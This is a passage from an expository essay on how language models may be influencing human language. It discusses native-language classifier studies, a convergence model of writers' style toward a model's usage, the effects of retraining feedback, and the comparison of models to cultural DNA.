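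These effects occur while people have a model's help. It is harder to establish whether language as a whole is losing variety, because other things were changing too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports on classifiers that try to recognise scientists' native languages from their English. Their scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between the earliest papers and those written since language models arrived. But most of the decline came before language models, with the largest drop around the time that neural machine translation spread. The further drop afterwards was not statistically significant. Chinese authors remained as easy to recognise as before or became easier, perhaps because they use different AI tools. Someone who compared only the first and last periods might have attributed the whole decline to language models.

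Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use a mathematical model to work out when a shared system would make writers alike. Each writer has a preferred style r and gradually moves towards a mixture of that style and the model's style q:

(1 − λ)r + λq.

The number λ measures how strongly writers conform to the model's usage, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose one writer chooses "explore" over "delve" 90% of the time, another does so 50% of the time, and the model does so 20% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 55% and 35%, and the gap between them halves from 40 points to 20.

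If developers keep retraining the model on what these two writers produce, the model moves to 70%, the average of their original preferences, and the writers settle at 80% and 60%. The gap is still 20 points, but the model's initial bias towards "delve" has disappeared. Retraining changes the norm that everyone moves towards without bringing equally conformist writers any closer together. Models that adapt to each writer can preserve more of the differences between writers.

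The calculation assumes that a retrained model reproduces the average of its data, which iterated learning gives us reason to doubt. A biased model would shift the norm further toward its biases at each retraining, and writers would partly adopt each shift. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations with simulations, so how strongly real writers conform remains to be measured.

### A store of culture or a new speaker

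Terrence Deacon argued in the 1990s that brains and languages co-evolved. *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon, 2025) proposes a different role for language models, comparable to that of DNA. In this account, DNA preserves useful patterns of a cell's activity in compressed form, outside that activity. A model likewise preserves patterns of human expression as "fossils", without the living situations that produced them. The patterns become meaningful again only when people interpret them, and people can then recombine them into something new that feeds back into the culture.

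The comparison fits the finding that a language decays when models pass it on without people. Even the filter that kept the structure intact relied on a model trained on human writing. But DNA is copied almost exactly, whereas a model produces new text with consistent preferences, such as for regular verbs or the word "delve". In that respect it is more like an influential speaker than a store of language. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) allow for both roles, describing AI as a mirror and an engine of culture. They warn that a model becomes less reliable for predicting where a culture is going once the model helps to change that culture.

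Models could also slow change by storing existing patterns. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that models may preserve today's norms by reproducing them around the world and shaping the text that later models learn from. It treats the models' effect on cultural diversity as an open question.

### Whether language has begun to adapt

Languages adapted to children because forms that children failed to learn died out. For a language to adapt to models in the same way, forms that models learn easily would have to replace forms that they don't. There is little sign of this. "Delve" is no easier for a model to learn than "explore", and it spread because ChatGPT used it often and people copied it. Leading models can also learn rare and irregular forms from the text they have, so those forms won't disappear because models fail to learn them. Children still learn to talk mainly from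 other people, and every spoken language still depends on children learning it.

Models have begun to influence English vocabulary, a weaker kind of change. Even there, Yakura and colleagues found that podcast speakers had adopted some of the words ChatGPT overuses, but the words it uses less than people do had not become less common. So far, models have adapted to people much more than people have adapted to models, since developers can retrain a model within months when its habits become noticeable.

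The chains of model output suggest that if models were reshaping English grammar, rare irregular forms such as "wrung" and constructions such as "It was the soup that was cold" would be among the first to decline. Many irregular verbs were becoming regular long before chatbots existed, so researchers would have to show that the change had sped up, both in unscripted speech and in text that a model may have edited.
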